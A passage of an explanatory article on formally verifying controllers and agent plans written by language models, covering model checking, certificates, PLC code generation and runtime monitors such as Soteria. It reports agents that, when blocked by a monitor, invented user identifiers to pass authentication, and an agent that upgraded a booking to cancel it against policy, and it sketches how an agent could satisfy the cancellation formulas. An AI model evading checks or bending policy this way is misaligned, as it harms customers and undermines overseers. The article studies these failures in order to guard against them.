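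NuSMV can store these sets as binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one variable after another and share identical parts. A diagram's size can depend heavily on the order of the variables. For (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ … ∨ (a₂₀ ∧ b₂₀), a diagram needs 42 nodes if it tests each a next to its b, but about two million if it tests all the a's first.

Bounded model checking, which both NuSMV and its successor nuXmv offer, turns the search for violations up to the chosen length into one large propositional formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. For two steps of the right-turn example, the question is whether

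stop₁ ∧ (turn₂ ↔ ¬car₁) ∧ car₂ ∧ turn₂

can be true. The solver answers yes, with no car at step 1 and a car at step 2, and this is the counterexample again.

nuXmv and similar programs can cover runs of every length by finding an inductive invariant, a condition that holds in every initial state, that every transition preserves, and that implies the formula. In the repair with *car in view*, the condition "if the vehicle is turning, no car is in the junction" is already an inductive invariant. It holds at the start because the vehicle is stopped, and after every transition because the vehicle turns only if no car was in view one step earlier, in which case none can be in the junction.

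### Testing, monitoring, proof and synthesis

Running the controller and watching what happens would be enough to find the fault in the right-turn example. If a car is equally likely to be present or absent at each step, a random simulation should reach D within a few steps. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing, a form of randomised testing, because it could be applied to projects with millions of lines of code and found bugs that developers fixed. But fuzzing cannot show that no bugs are left, which is one reason Donaldson never gave up formal methods completely.

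Runtime monitoring evaluates the formula on the run in progress. The two-state automaton above could serve as the monitor in a vehicle. It observes the real controller in real traffic, so it does not need an environment model, but it still depends on the sensors. It reports a violation only when the system enters D, and by then the vehicle is turning in front of the car. Monitoring is more useful for a formula that fails early enough for an emergency brake to help. Like a recording, a monitor can never show that a liveness formula such as F turn has failed.

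In theorem proving, a person or a language model writes a mathematical proof and a small program checks each inference. Proofs can cover infinitely many states, such as a road with any number of cars, but they used to require enormous effort. Donaldson cites the operating system kernel seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof. The language models of late 2025 greatly reduced this effort. With their help, Donaldson completed a sizeable proof in the proof assistant Lean without having used it before. Donaldson expects less from them in automatic model checking, because a more capable language model cannot make a system's state space smaller. A proof checker, like a model checker, cannot detect that someone has stated the wrong theorem.

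Synthesis computes a controller from a formula. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) contrasts this with verification, which checks whether a system that already includes a controller satisfies the formula. In synthesis, the choice of action is still open, and an algorithm has to find a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. The resulting controller is correct by construction, so it needs no separate check if the synthesis program works properly.

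A formula is realizable if such a strategy exists. This is a stronger condition than being satisfiable, which requires only one run. Consider

G(car → ¬turn) ∧ G F turn,

which asks for a vehicle that never turns in front of a car but keeps turning again and again. A run without cars satisfies it. But it is not realizable, since the environment can keep a car at the junction forever. Under the assumption G F ¬car, a controller that acts on the current reading can satisfy it. One that chooses a step ahead still cannot. The environment can keep the road clear until the controller's first turn, send a car at that step, and keep the road clear from then on. If the controller never turns, the road stays clear and G F turn fails. The delay makes the specification unrealizable, and a synthesis program would report this before anybody had written a controller.

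Deciding realizability is much harder than model checking. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that for LTL the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. With n = 5 this is already about four billion. Many synthesis programs therefore accept only a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". Formulas in it have the form "assumptions → guarantees", and each side may contain three things:

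- conditions on the initial state,
- conditions of the form G(…) about the current and the next step,
- conditions of the form G F(…), which must hold again and again.

The example with the assumption G F ¬car fits this form. Algorithms for GR(1) take time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of propositions.

Synthesis removes the need to trust a language model's controller, but it makes the formula more important. A synthesis program given only G(car → ¬turn) may return a controller that never moves the vehicle. If a language model wrote the formula, there is also no independently written controller whose violation of it could expose a mistake in the formula.

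### Errors in the verdict

The last of the six premises behind a passed check is that the checker's verdict is right. The best recent evidence comes from *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025), which covers a recurring contest for programs that check circuit designs. The contest required most verdicts to come with evidence that a separate program could examine. In the tracks for circuits described bit by bit, 9 of the 992 certificates for "the property holds" were incorrect, as were 23 of the 833 counterexamples. Faulty evidence leaves a verdict unsupported but does not prove it wrong. Many of the entries are research programs under active development, so these rates probably overstate the risk with a mature checker. For instance, none of nuXmv's 107 counterexamples in the liveness track were incorrect.

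Checking ordinary source code is harder, because programming languages have many odd features. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) found 21 cases in which one tool reported that a property held and another reported that it failed. In 16 of them, only UltimateTaipan reported a failure. Two of the tools ignored variables declared inside a switch statement. This is worse than a crash, because the user gets a verdict on a different program without any warning. The tested versions are old and the developers have fixed at least one of the bugs, but a controller written as code brings the same risk.

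The SAT and related solvers inside a checker can also be wrong. In bounded model checking, "no violation" means that the solver answered "unsatisfiable", which by itself gives the user nothing to inspect. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including the widely used z3, and defects in three programs meant to check solvers' proofs. Donaldson has found bugs in commercial verification tools by fuzzing them, but is not fully convinced that such bugs do much harm in practice. For a controller with 2,048 states, a wrong formula seems far more likely to cause a false pass than a bug in NuSMV.

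A check may also end without a verdict. In the 2025 contest, each program had an hour on a 16-core machine, and organisers had removed the easy problems. Of the 594 bit-level problems, 86 were not solved by any program, nor were 171 of the 640 that described circuits at a higher level. An automatic pipeline that only searches the output for a reported violation can wrongly treat a time-out or an error message as a pass. Yang and colleagues' printed script asks NuSMV to check formulas named phi_1 and phi_2, but the printed module names them sample_phi_1 and sample_phi_2. Run as printed, the script would not produce a verdict on either formula.

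The main remedy for wrong verdicts is a certificate that a simpler program can check. A counterexample already serves as a certificate, because a simulator can replay it. For a pass, the certificate can be an inductive invariant, which reduces a claim about endless runs to a few conditions on single states and transitions. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the certificate is a second circuit. A SAT solver checks two conditions which establish that the invariant holds in that circuit at the start and after every step, and three more that relate the circuit to the original design.

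In the 2024 contest, validating every certificate from the winning program, ric3, added 34 per cent to its total running time. Froleyks and colleagues also found that ric3 beat an established checker that produces no certificates, even with the validation time included.

The format does not cover liveness, and the 2025 liveness track required evidence only when a checker reported a violation. Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *Certifying rlive*, address this gap by generating liveness proofs with nuXmv and checking them in the theorem prover PVS. For CTL, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, have the checker answer random queries about its computation. In their experiments, the probability of accepting a wrong result was below one in a million, but their program was on average almost six times slower than NuSMV.

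Certificates also make it safer to let language models work on the checkers themselves. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) has a language model rewrite parts of a hardware model checker to make it faster, and rejects any version whose proofs or counterexamples fail an independent check. Philipp goes further and has AI agents write the certificate checkers, along with proofs that these are correct, while people review only the specifications.

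A certificate supports a verdict only on the problem that the checker read. Philipp found one solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one it had received. The same mismatch can occur earlier, when a program translates a language model's answer into the checker's input.

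## From a language model's answer to a controller that can be checked

The first of the six premises is that the checked controller is the one that runs. How hard this is to meet depends on what the language model writes. If it writes prose, a program has to turn the sentences into a controller. With code, the checker and the machine can at least start from the same text. In a software agent, the language model often still controls the agent after the check, and it can depart from the plan that passed.

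### Building a state machine from sentences

Yang and colleagues called their 2022 method GLM2FSA, short for generative language model to finite state automaton. It sends the language model a prompt such as "Steps for: Cross the road at the traffic light". GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, answered with roughly this list:

1. Locate the traffic light.
2. Wait for the light to turn green.
3. Look both ways.
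4. Cross the road if no cars are coming.

A grammar program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and picks out the verb phrases, such as "cross road". It reduces words to their basic forms, so that a change of tense does not create a new action. A verb phrase counts as an action unless a keyword marks it as a condition, and the conditions become atomic propositions. Each step of the list becomes one state of the controller, and the keywords determine the transitions. In this table, A is an action and C is a condition:

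| Wording of the step | What the controller does in that state |
|---|---|
| A | does A and goes to the next step |
| proceed to [1] | does nothing and goes to step 1 |
| if C, A | does A and goes on if C is true, otherwise does nothing and stays |
| wait for C, then A | the same as "if C, A" |
| A until C | repeats A while C is false, then goes on |

The table translates "if" as "wait until". This works for "cross the road if no cars are coming", but "if a pedestrian is in front, sound the horn" would become a state in which the vehicle waits for a pedestrian to appear. To avoid this, the text needs a second "if" sentence for the opposite case. The checker can expose the mistake only if some formula requires the vehicle to make progress.

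### Repair from counterexamples

Yang and colleagues checked the road-crossing controller against this formula:

(traffic light ∧ G F(green ∧ ¬car)) → F goal

The formula requires the pedestrian to reach the other side eventually, provided that a green light and an empty road coincide again and again. The rule against crossing on red is in the environment model rather than the formula. In that model, crossing on red leads to a state from which the pedestrian cannot reach the other side.

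The first check failed because the environment model requires an action called "approach pedestrian crossing", which GPT-3's list did not contain. A user read the counterexample and asked GPT-3 to add the action. The second check failed because the light can turn red again while the pedestrian waits for cars to pass. The user then asked GPT-3 to make crossing depend on both the light and the cars, and the third check passed. The model checker found the faults, but a person worked out each fix, and GPT-3 did little more than edit the sentences.

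GLM2FSA can also repair a controller automatically, using only the verdict and not the counterexample. It asks the language model to split every step into substeps, checks the larger controller, and repeats this up to a fixed depth. Once a version passes, GLM2FSA goes back through the substeps and removes each group that isn't needed to pass. This keeps the controller small, but it also deletes any precaution that no formula requires.

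### Where the translation changes the meaning

The second road-crossing fault probably comes as much from the translation as from GPT-3. Few people told to wait for green, look both ways and cross if no cars are coming would then cross on red. The state machine does so because each transition depends only on the conditions named in its own sentence, not on those from earlier steps.

The right-turn fault, in which a car arrives after the vehicle's only look to the left, has the same cause. In NuSMV's counterexample, the light has also turned back to red by then. Llama 2's original fifth instruction was "If it is safe, turn your vehicle right." Because the fixed vocabulary has no proposition called *safe*, Llama 2 replaced "it is safe" with the absence of a pedestrian on the right when Yang and colleagues asked it to restate its steps. A driver following the original sentence would probably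 have looked left again, so the rewording may have introduced the fault that the checker found.

In this case the rewording made the controller worse than the original text, and the check detected the error. A rewording that makes the controller better than the text is more dangerous. Suppose the original instruction is "turn right when you feel ready", and the rewording adds the missing conditions about cars and pedestrians. The resulting controller passes the check, but that result does not apply to the original instruction. Premise 1 therefore requires the vehicle to run the state machine itself, not the text it came from.

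Even the state machine can change when it is translated for the model checker. A GLM2FSA controller outputs nothing while it waits, but the NuSMV modules published by Yang and colleagues have no empty action and use *stop* instead. If the vehicle's software responds to a missing command by continuing the previous one, the vehicle may keep moving in situations where the checked controller would stop it.

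Differences in vocabulary can also cause errors. A controller and an environment model from different sources often use different phrases for the same action, and the checker treats these phrases as unrelated. GLM2FSA therefore asks the language model whether the two phrases in each possible pair have the same effect, which takes 190 questions for twenty phrases. In a test on restarting a modem and router, Yang and colleagues took the environment model from an internet provider's instructions, and GPT-3 answered that disconnecting the router's power source and turning off the router were the same.

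If the language model wrongly treats two phrases as different, the likely result is a false alarm, which somebody will investigate. But if it wrongly treats them as the same, a faulty controller can pass. The same language model whose work is being checked makes these judgments, and no other program or person reviews them.

### Training a language model on the checker's verdicts

The user in the road-crossing example had to correct each answer by hand. In 2023 Yang and colleagues tried instead to train the language model so that its first answer would be better. They called the method DPO-AF, for direct preference optimization via automated feedback. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. If P is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the original model gave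 to it, training increases

[log P(better) − log P₀(better)] − [log P(worse) − log P₀(worse)].

DPO-AF uses a model checker to decide which of two answers is better, a judgment people usually make. Yang and colleagues sampled several answers to each driving task from the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, converted each answer into a controller, and counted how many of the fifteen formulas it satisfied. They treated the answer with the higher count as the better one. They collected about 3,000 pairs this way. A task with m answers gives up to m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so ten tasks with 25 answers each would be enough.

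The controllers satisfied about 60 per cent of the formulas before training, or nine of the fifteen, and more than 90 per cent afterwards. They also satisfied more formulas on tasks that were not in the training data. For the right turn, the new answer put the check for cars and pedestrians in the same instruction as the turn. This removed the gap between checking and turning, and the resulting controller satisfied all fifteen formulas.

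These figures are good evidence that a checker can replace human raters when the aim is to satisfy a given set of formulas, but weaker evidence of better driving. The validation tasks were new, but the formulas were the same fifteen used in training, and a vehicle that never moves would satisfy at least twelve of them. Rewording errors also affect training. Yang and colleagues hoped that training would reduce these errors, because a bad rewording often produces a controller that violates a formula. But if a rewording turns a vague answer into a compliant controller, training rewards the vague answer.

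Counting formulas also gives some dangers more weight than others, because the formulas overlap. A controller that turns right on red in front of a car breaks several formulas. One that drives straight at a pedestrian on a green light, and stops later, breaks only one. If the two controllers have no other faults, the training favours the one that drives at the pedestrian.

In the Carla runs, a larger share of the recorded drives satisfied each of the five formulas after training than before. Yang and colleagues conclude that simulation can stand in for model checking where no environment model exists. Both methods show improvement on the five formulas, but that seems too little evidence for this conclusion, since a simulator can easily miss the one moment at which a car arrives. The runs are more useful as a test of the translation. If the environment model is complete, a controller that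 passes the check can't violate the formula in the simulator. A violation would show that the environment model is missing something or that the checker examined a different controller.

Other training methods use different feedback. The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a 2025 framework that trains tool-using agents by reinforcement learning in a sandbox, with rewards based on whether an action is benign, malicious or sensitive. The industrial systems described below do not change the language model's weights and use feedback only while the model is writing a particular program.

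### Industrial controllers, where the answer is code

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that operates equipment such as pumps, valves and railway signals. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC-PLC+* that a PLC repeats a fixed scan cycle, usually every 1 to 100 milliseconds. In each cycle, it copies all the sensor readings into memory, runs its program on that frozen copy, and then sets its outputs. One cycle corresponds naturally to one step of a run. Engineers, and now language models, can write the program in Structured Text, a language similar to Pascal.

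The program is already a controller, so nobody has to extract one from prose. The checker still needs a translation, however. PLCverif, a tool from the physics laboratory CERN, does this automatically, and Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022) describe the steps in *PLCverif*:

1. It parses the PLC program into a graph of program locations and the transitions between them.
2. The user picks a sentence template and fills in the program's variables. One template says that whenever α is true at the end of a cycle, β is true there too. Each template has a fixed translation into temporal logic.
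3. PLCverif removes the parts of the graph that cannot affect this requirement.
4. It passes the rest to an existing checker, such as NuSMV or nuXmv, and translates any counterexample back into the program's own variables.

PLCverif lets each input take any value in every cycle. This over-approximates the plant, which is safe but takes a lot of computation, because a single 16-bit input has 65,536 possible values.

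The machine's compiler and the checker's parser now read the same text but may interpret it differently. PLCverif can export the values from a counterexample, so an engineer can confirm a reported fault by replaying it in a simulator or on a real PLC. A pass can't be confirmed this way because it produces no counterexample.

The risk is greater when the program must first be translated into another language. PLCverif does not accept ladder diagrams, the graphical notation that Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior say accounts for more than 60 per cent of installed PLCs in North American and Japanese manufacturing. Engineers must convert these programs to use PLCverif, and if they make a mistake in the conversion, they check the wrong program. The ESBMC-PLC+ tool reads ladder diagrams directly. An earlier version left timers out when it translated the graphical form, so it could not verify programs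 that depended on them. The new version models timers as variables that keep their values from one cycle to the next.

PLCverif's default checker is also bounded. If a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, a search through 100 cycles covers one second of operation. ESBMC-PLC+ uses k-induction, which can cover runs of any length. It first checks that the property holds for the first k cycles. It then checks that whenever the property holds for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

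### Generate, compile, check and repair

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that put a language model into a loop with such tools. In a typical loop, the language model writes a program from a requirement, and a compiler checks it for syntax and type errors. If there are any, the language model receives the error messages and tries again. Once the program compiles, a model checker checks it against formal properties and returns a counterexample for each failure. The language model uses these counterexamples for the next repair. The loop ends when everything passes or the budget runs out.

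LLM4PLC (2024) uses feedback from a compiler and a model checker, and a person guides the repairs. Agents4PLC gives the work to several AI agents and runs PLCverif inside the loop. AutoPLC relies on the compiler, examples of earlier programs, and suggested library functions.

Engineers at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA developed SemaPLC, in which a language model reviews its program against a checklist, compiles it, and runs a test copy with forced inputs to see whether the outputs are right. SemaPLC does not use a model checker while writing the program. Tu and colleagues used one only for the final evaluation, and none of the systems had access to the properties it checked.

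The examination has 117 tasks, each a self-contained piece of PLC code, with 607 properties between them. The tasks come from the Agents4PLC benchmark, though Tu and colleagues revised 53 of them, partly to correct faulty properties. Each system ran with seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| System | Feedback while writing | Mean verified-pass rate | Lowest and highest of the seven models |
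|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | compiler, model checker, user | 30.2% | 13.7% and 44.4% |
| SemaPLC without its tools and instructions | none from tools | 55.3% | 34.2% and 71.8% |
| AutoPLC | compiler | 62.4% | 49.6% and 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | model checker | 63.9% | 53.8% and 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | checklist, compiler, test runs | 72.6% | 67.5% and 82.1% |

The name "verified pass" is misleading because a program needs to satisfy only 80 per cent of its properties to get one. A program with five properties, which is about the average, can violate one of them and still pass, even if that one concerns the emergency stop. Under the six premises, every formula has to hold, so the same program would fail.

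The measure is too strict in another respect, because it counts a property as unsatisfied when PLCverif cannot reach a verdict on it. In a separate set of 1,293 programs from SemaPLC, about 23 per cent of the properties had no verdict, including all 174 properties of programs that contained a common type of timer. A correct program with such a timer would therefore fail. The rates are useful for comparing systems, but they do not measure how many programs are correct.

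SemaPLC had the highest rate with every language model. Its average lead over Agents4PLC was 8.7 percentage points, or about ten tasks. With GPT-5.5 it was only three tasks ahead of AutoPLC, and Tu and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so that difference could be due to chance. The tools helped weaker models most, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate, for example, rising from 34.2 to 67.5 per cent.

SemaPLC did best when a model checker tested the systems' programs, even though it does not use a model checker itself. This is probably partly because a program has to compile before it can satisfy a specification, and the tools and instructions raised SemaPLC's average compilation rate from 85.5 to 99.2 per cent. The systems also differ in their prompts and in how many repairs they allow, so the comparison does not show that counterexamples are useless for repair. LLM4PLC's low score may reflect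 its reliance on a user.

### Edits after a check

A repair loop also threatens premise 1. Suppose a program passes its safety check but fails a test of its display, and the language model edits it to correct the display. The safety verdict then applies only to the older version. A person might judge the edit harmless, but changing one initial value can affect many properties, and a language model's assurance that the edit affected none of them is weak evidence.

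SemaPLC deletes every verdict whenever the controller program changes, and all the required checks must run again. The software that runs the loop, not the language model, determines when the work is finished. It also compares each reported pass with the log of tool calls. If the log doesn't support the report, the check counts as not done. Each check allows at most two repairs, and an edit does not reset that count. If the limits are reached before the work is finished, the system returns the controller program as incomplete.

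Before delivery, SemaPLC computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with that of the last version that compiled. This check protects premise 1 more directly than the other systems described here do, and it takes very little computation. However, it protects the premise fully only for compilation. The tests run on a separate copy with extra code for forcing inputs, so their results apply to the delivered program only if that copy behaves like it.

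The same rule would suit any controller that a language model keeps revising. For GLM2FSA, it would mean repeating the check after any change to the prompt, the rewording, the list of synonyms or the state machine.

### Plans for software agents

A software agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that can look up a booking, send an email or delete a file. The survey by Dantas and colleagues covers 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for such agents. Fifteen cover methods that run checks before the agent acts, eight cover methods that intervene while it is acting, and six cover methods that evaluate the record afterwards.

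AgentProof checks an agent's workflow beforehand. It extracts a graph of the workflow from the source code and tests it against temporal rules, which takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 55 per cent broke a rule about human approval. The method needs a graph that exists in advance, but many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

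Agent-C stops a language model from completing a tool call that breaks a rule, intervening while the model is still writing the call. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and slightly increased the share of tasks it completed. Checks made after a call has run, often by a second language model, can help with audits and later improvements, but they come too late to prevent an action such as a deletion.

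Blocking unsafe actions does not by itself produce good results. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax", and caution that the figure comes from a single study. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

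*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid the loss by giving the agent a checked plan to fall back on. One of its test domains is airline customer service, where an agent must confirm that the passenger has not flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it. The formula for this rule requires that, for every call *c* that cancels a reservation, an earlier call *c′* checked the same reservation and returned "true".

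This resembles the precedence pattern in LTL, but LTL's propositions are fixed in advance, so LTL would need a separate pair for each reservation. He and colleagues instead use first-order logic, which can refer to "the same reservation" directly. Their method is not LTL model checking, though it also checks whether every run of a finite plan satisfies the property.

The language model writes its plan in a small programming language with states, tool calls and conditions. In one example, the plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, cancels if this was within 24 hours, and otherwise refuses. Soteria translates the plan and the rules into statements for Dafny, a program that attempts to prove such statements automatically. There are three kinds of check:

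- Every tool call must receive inputs that the tool accepts.
- The plan must never get stuck. In the example, "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case.
- Every path through the plan must satisfy the rules.

For the third check, Soteria adds an imaginary log of tool calls to the plan. In the example, the path that cancels the reservation ends with a log that contains one cancellation and no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. The language model receives the failed rule and revises the plan, with up to eight retries in the main experiments. Soteria does not allow a plan to return to an earlier state, so every path ends and Soteria does not need to search for cycles as an LTL checker does.

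### When the checked plan is not what runs

In Soteria's normal mode, premise 1 is false by design. A language model carries out the task and is given the verified plan as a flowchart, but it may call any tool. If the retries run out, a plan may also run without having passed every check. Soteria therefore adds a monitor that uses the record of earlier calls to check each proposed tool call, and blocks any call that would break a rule.

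He and colleagues measured what each part contributed on 50 airline tasks. This table gives the number of rule violations:

| Version of the system | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 13 | 27 |
| Checked plan | 10 | 24 |
| Checked plan with reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Checking the plan had little effect on the number of violations. In a related experiment with GPT-5.4-mini and reusable parts, 65 of 68 plans passed every check, so most of the remaining violations probably occurred because the language model departed from a good plan. Proving that a plan is correct therefore does not guarantee that the agent will behave correctly.

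Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the next steps in a fully verified plan. That comes much closer to satisfying premise 1, but it also blocks harmless calls that are not in the plan. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, for example, strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan does not include it. The monitor checks the calls the agent actually makes, so it matters less whether the agent follows the plan. The guarantee then depends on every tool call passing through the monitor.

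The plan still has two uses. The agent can use it to find another way forward after a blocked call, and checking it can deal with duties that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. No single call violates this rule, so a monitor can detect a missing read only when the task is over. Before the agent starts, the plan check can require this read on every successful path.

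In tests with four language models on 207 tasks across three domains, Soteria's agents committed no violations and completed more tasks without a violation than any of the four alternatives. With Claude Opus 4.6, they succeeded on 88 per cent of the airline tasks, against 56 per cent for the best alternative. The advantage is less certain with smaller models. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and the best alternative 48.0 per cent, with overlapping margins of error.

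Soteria also reduced task completion in the third domain, which involves long tasks with files and documents. Without any guard, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of these tasks, but it completed only 11.6 per cent without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6 per cent, all within the rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the violations would have done.

The absence of violations shows only that the monitor works, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the experiment uses to count violations. A language model drafted these formulas from the written policies, and He and colleagues spent a few hours per domain validating them by hand. They still found wrong and missing formulas when they audited the results.

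The printed formulas still appear to have one weakness. The airline allows customers to cancel business-class reservations, and in one test an unguarded agent upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the booking. He and colleagues count this as a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their formula requires only that some earlier lookup showed a business-class reservation. An agent can therefore satisfy both cancellation formulas if it upgrades the booking, looks it up again, confirms that no flights have been flown and then cancels.

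## Whether the environment model and the sensor readings match the world

A vehicle can run the controller that passed the check and still turn in front of a car. Something may happen at the junction that the environment model leaves out, which makes premise 2 false, or the camera may miss the car, which makes premise 3 false. The model checker can't detect either problem because it has no access to the junction or the camera. But engineers can build the model so that many of its inaccuracies are harmless.

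### Models that allow more than the world does

A pass on an over-approximate environment model, one that allows everything the world can do and perhaps more, is valid for the real system because of a chain of inclusions:

runs in the world ⊆ runs in the model ⊆ runs that satisfy the formula

The first inclusion holds because the model over-approximates the world, and the second holds because the controller passed the check. This argument works for every LTL formula, including liveness formulas, because an LTL formula must hold on all runs, so removing runs cannot make it false. It does not work for every CTL formula. For example, AG EF stop could hold only because the model includes a path to a stop that is impossible on the road.

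Yang and colleagues mention an extreme version, in which the model has a state for every combination of propositions and a transition between every pair of states. With ten propositions, that is 1,024 states and about a million transitions. Such a model can't leave out a transition, but Yang and colleagues warn that checking it takes much more computation.

False alarms are probably the bigger problem for a model of this size, because a symbolic checker such as NuSMV can represent "anything can follow anything" by omitting constraints. One such false alarm is a run in which a car stays at the junction forever, so a careful vehicle never turns.

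To remove false alarms, designers have to restrict the model, and each restriction is an assumption about the world. The assumption that no car stays at a junction forever is easy to accept, but the earlier one based on the camera's range needs evidence about how fast people drive.

Yang and colleagues' usual procedure adds a transition to the model only if the system supports it, so if the designers forget one, some real behaviour goes unchecked. If they instead start with every transition and remove only those that cause false alarms, forgetting to remove one causes at most another false alarm.

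### The condition of "complete information"

Yang and colleagues state a theorem about when a pass carries over to the real system. Let R be any sequence recorded while the controller C operates the real system. If the environment model M captures what they call "complete information", then

M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ implies R ⊨ Φ.

Their proof runs backwards. If some recording violated Φ, the complete model would contain the same sequence, so the check would have failed.

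The theorem depends on the definition of complete information, which requires the model to capture all the transitions (σ, ¬σ) that the system allows, where σ is any single proposition or action. Read literally, this is too weak, because it considers each proposition separately. Suppose a controller decides one step ahead, and turns if the light is green and there is no car. The formula forbids turning on red in front of a car:

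G(turn → (green ∨ ¬car))

A model might allow the light to change and a car to arrive or leave, but never both at the same step. After a step with a green light and no car, the next step can then have a red light or a car but not both, so the formula holds. On a real road, the light can turn red just as a car arrives, and the vehicle then turns on red in front of the car. The verification result therefore does not carry over to the real road, even though the model includes every individual change.

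The definition should instead require every transition between complete combinations of propositions. Yang and colleagues' procedure for building models considers complete combinations, so they may have meant this. With one state for each combination, the theorem then becomes the over-approximation argument.

It still covers only safety formulas, because a recording can end before the vehicle has satisfied a liveness formula such as F stop.

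The theorem does not help an engineer find out whether a model is complete. Yang and colleagues suggest using trials to check. One could log the propositions at every step of many drives and look for a transition that the model lacks, since even one would show that the model is incomplete. Finding none is weak evidence of completeness, because there are about a million possible transitions and the ones a designer forgets are likely to be rare on the road too.

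### When a sensor is wrong

The right-turn rule is about cars, but the controller acts on readings. If *car seen* stands for the camera's reading, the checker has established

G(car seen → ¬turn),

whereas the people at the junction need G(car → ¬turn). The second formula follows from the first if G(car → car seen) is true, which means that the camera never misses a car. Phantom cars cannot break this rule, though they can keep the vehicle waiting. With traffic lights, the dangerous mistake is to read red as green, and the opposite mistake only causes delay. So a safety rule usually needs less than premise 3 in full, but it needs protection against one kind of error without exception.

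Yang and colleagues argue that if a vision model is equally accurate in simulation and reality, their controllers will behave consistently in both, because they act only on visual observations. Controllers that satisfy the critical specifications in simulation would then also satisfy them in reality. To test whether accuracy is equal, Yang and colleagues ran the object detector Grounded SAM on images from the Carla simulator and on real driving images from the NuImage dataset. At each level of the detector's confidence, its accuracy was about the same in the two sets. They conclude that the controllers can move to real vehicles with "the same degree of formal guarantee".

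This doesn't follow. Suppose the detector is equally accurate in both settings, missing one car in a hundred. In either setting, the vehicle can then turn in front of a missed car, and doing so once breaks a rule that must always hold. If misses are independent, the chance of meeting a hundred cars without a miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Equal accuracy might support a claim that the failure *rate* is similar, but only if the errors occur in similar situations. A detector with the same average accuracy could make most of its real-world errors at night. Grouping results by confidence may also hide the worst errors, since a car that the detector misses has no confidence score. The simulated drives seem not to have tested the detector at all, because the controllers' propositions came from Carla's own information about the scene.

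Engineers can instead put sensor errors into the environment model, with *car* and *car seen* as separate propositions. If the detector may be wrong at any time, only a vehicle that never turns can pass the check. But suppose that

- every car is in view for at least one step before it enters the junction, and
- the detector never misses a car at two successive steps.

A controller that turns only if the current and previous readings are both clear will then never turn while a car is in the junction. The passing result now depends on two explicit claims that engineers can investigate.

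The second claim is unlikely to be strictly true, but one can estimate how often it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, then both fail together at most once in n² cases. If a detector misses one car in a hundred and its errors are independent, it would miss the same car in two successive images once in 10,000 times. But errors on successive images of a dark car at night are far from independent. The errors of a camera and a radar are closer to independent, though heavy rain may affect both.

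### Programs in a simulated plant

Yang and colleagues' check assumes that every action succeeds. In a factory, this assumption can fail even when nothing is broken, because machines take time to move. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises before the gripper has secured the workpiece and leaves it behind.

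The program issues its commands in the right order, so it satisfies

G(lift → close command),

but it violates

G(lift → holding).

If the model has the gripper close as soon as the program commands it, both formulas hold and the checker misses the fault. An over-approximating model lets the gripper take any time in its permitted range. In one PLCWorld task this range is 0.10 to 0.20 seconds, or 10 to 20 scan cycles, so a checker would find a failing run for a program that waits only 15 cycles. The obvious fix is to wait until a sensor reports *holding*, but the result then depends on premise 3 again.

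PLCWorld judges each program by running it in a closed loop with a simulated plant, not by using a model checker. After every scan cycle, the simulator moves the devices and workpieces according to the program's outputs, and their new state determines the next sensor readings. In PLCverif's model, by contrast, each input can take any value in any cycle. A sensor may signal that the gripper is holding something before the gripper has closed, or may never signal it, so a check can't show that a program that waits for the sensor ever finishes its task.

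The benchmark has 100 tasks, half about moving devices and half about handling materials. Kim and colleagues invented the tasks but based them on 2,201 project files and engineering documents from industry. Each task runs under several conditions, with different starting states, response times or incoming requests, which gives 473 combinations of task and condition. An easy task involves one basic function, a medium task several functions of one job, and a hard task several independent jobs that share equipment or space.

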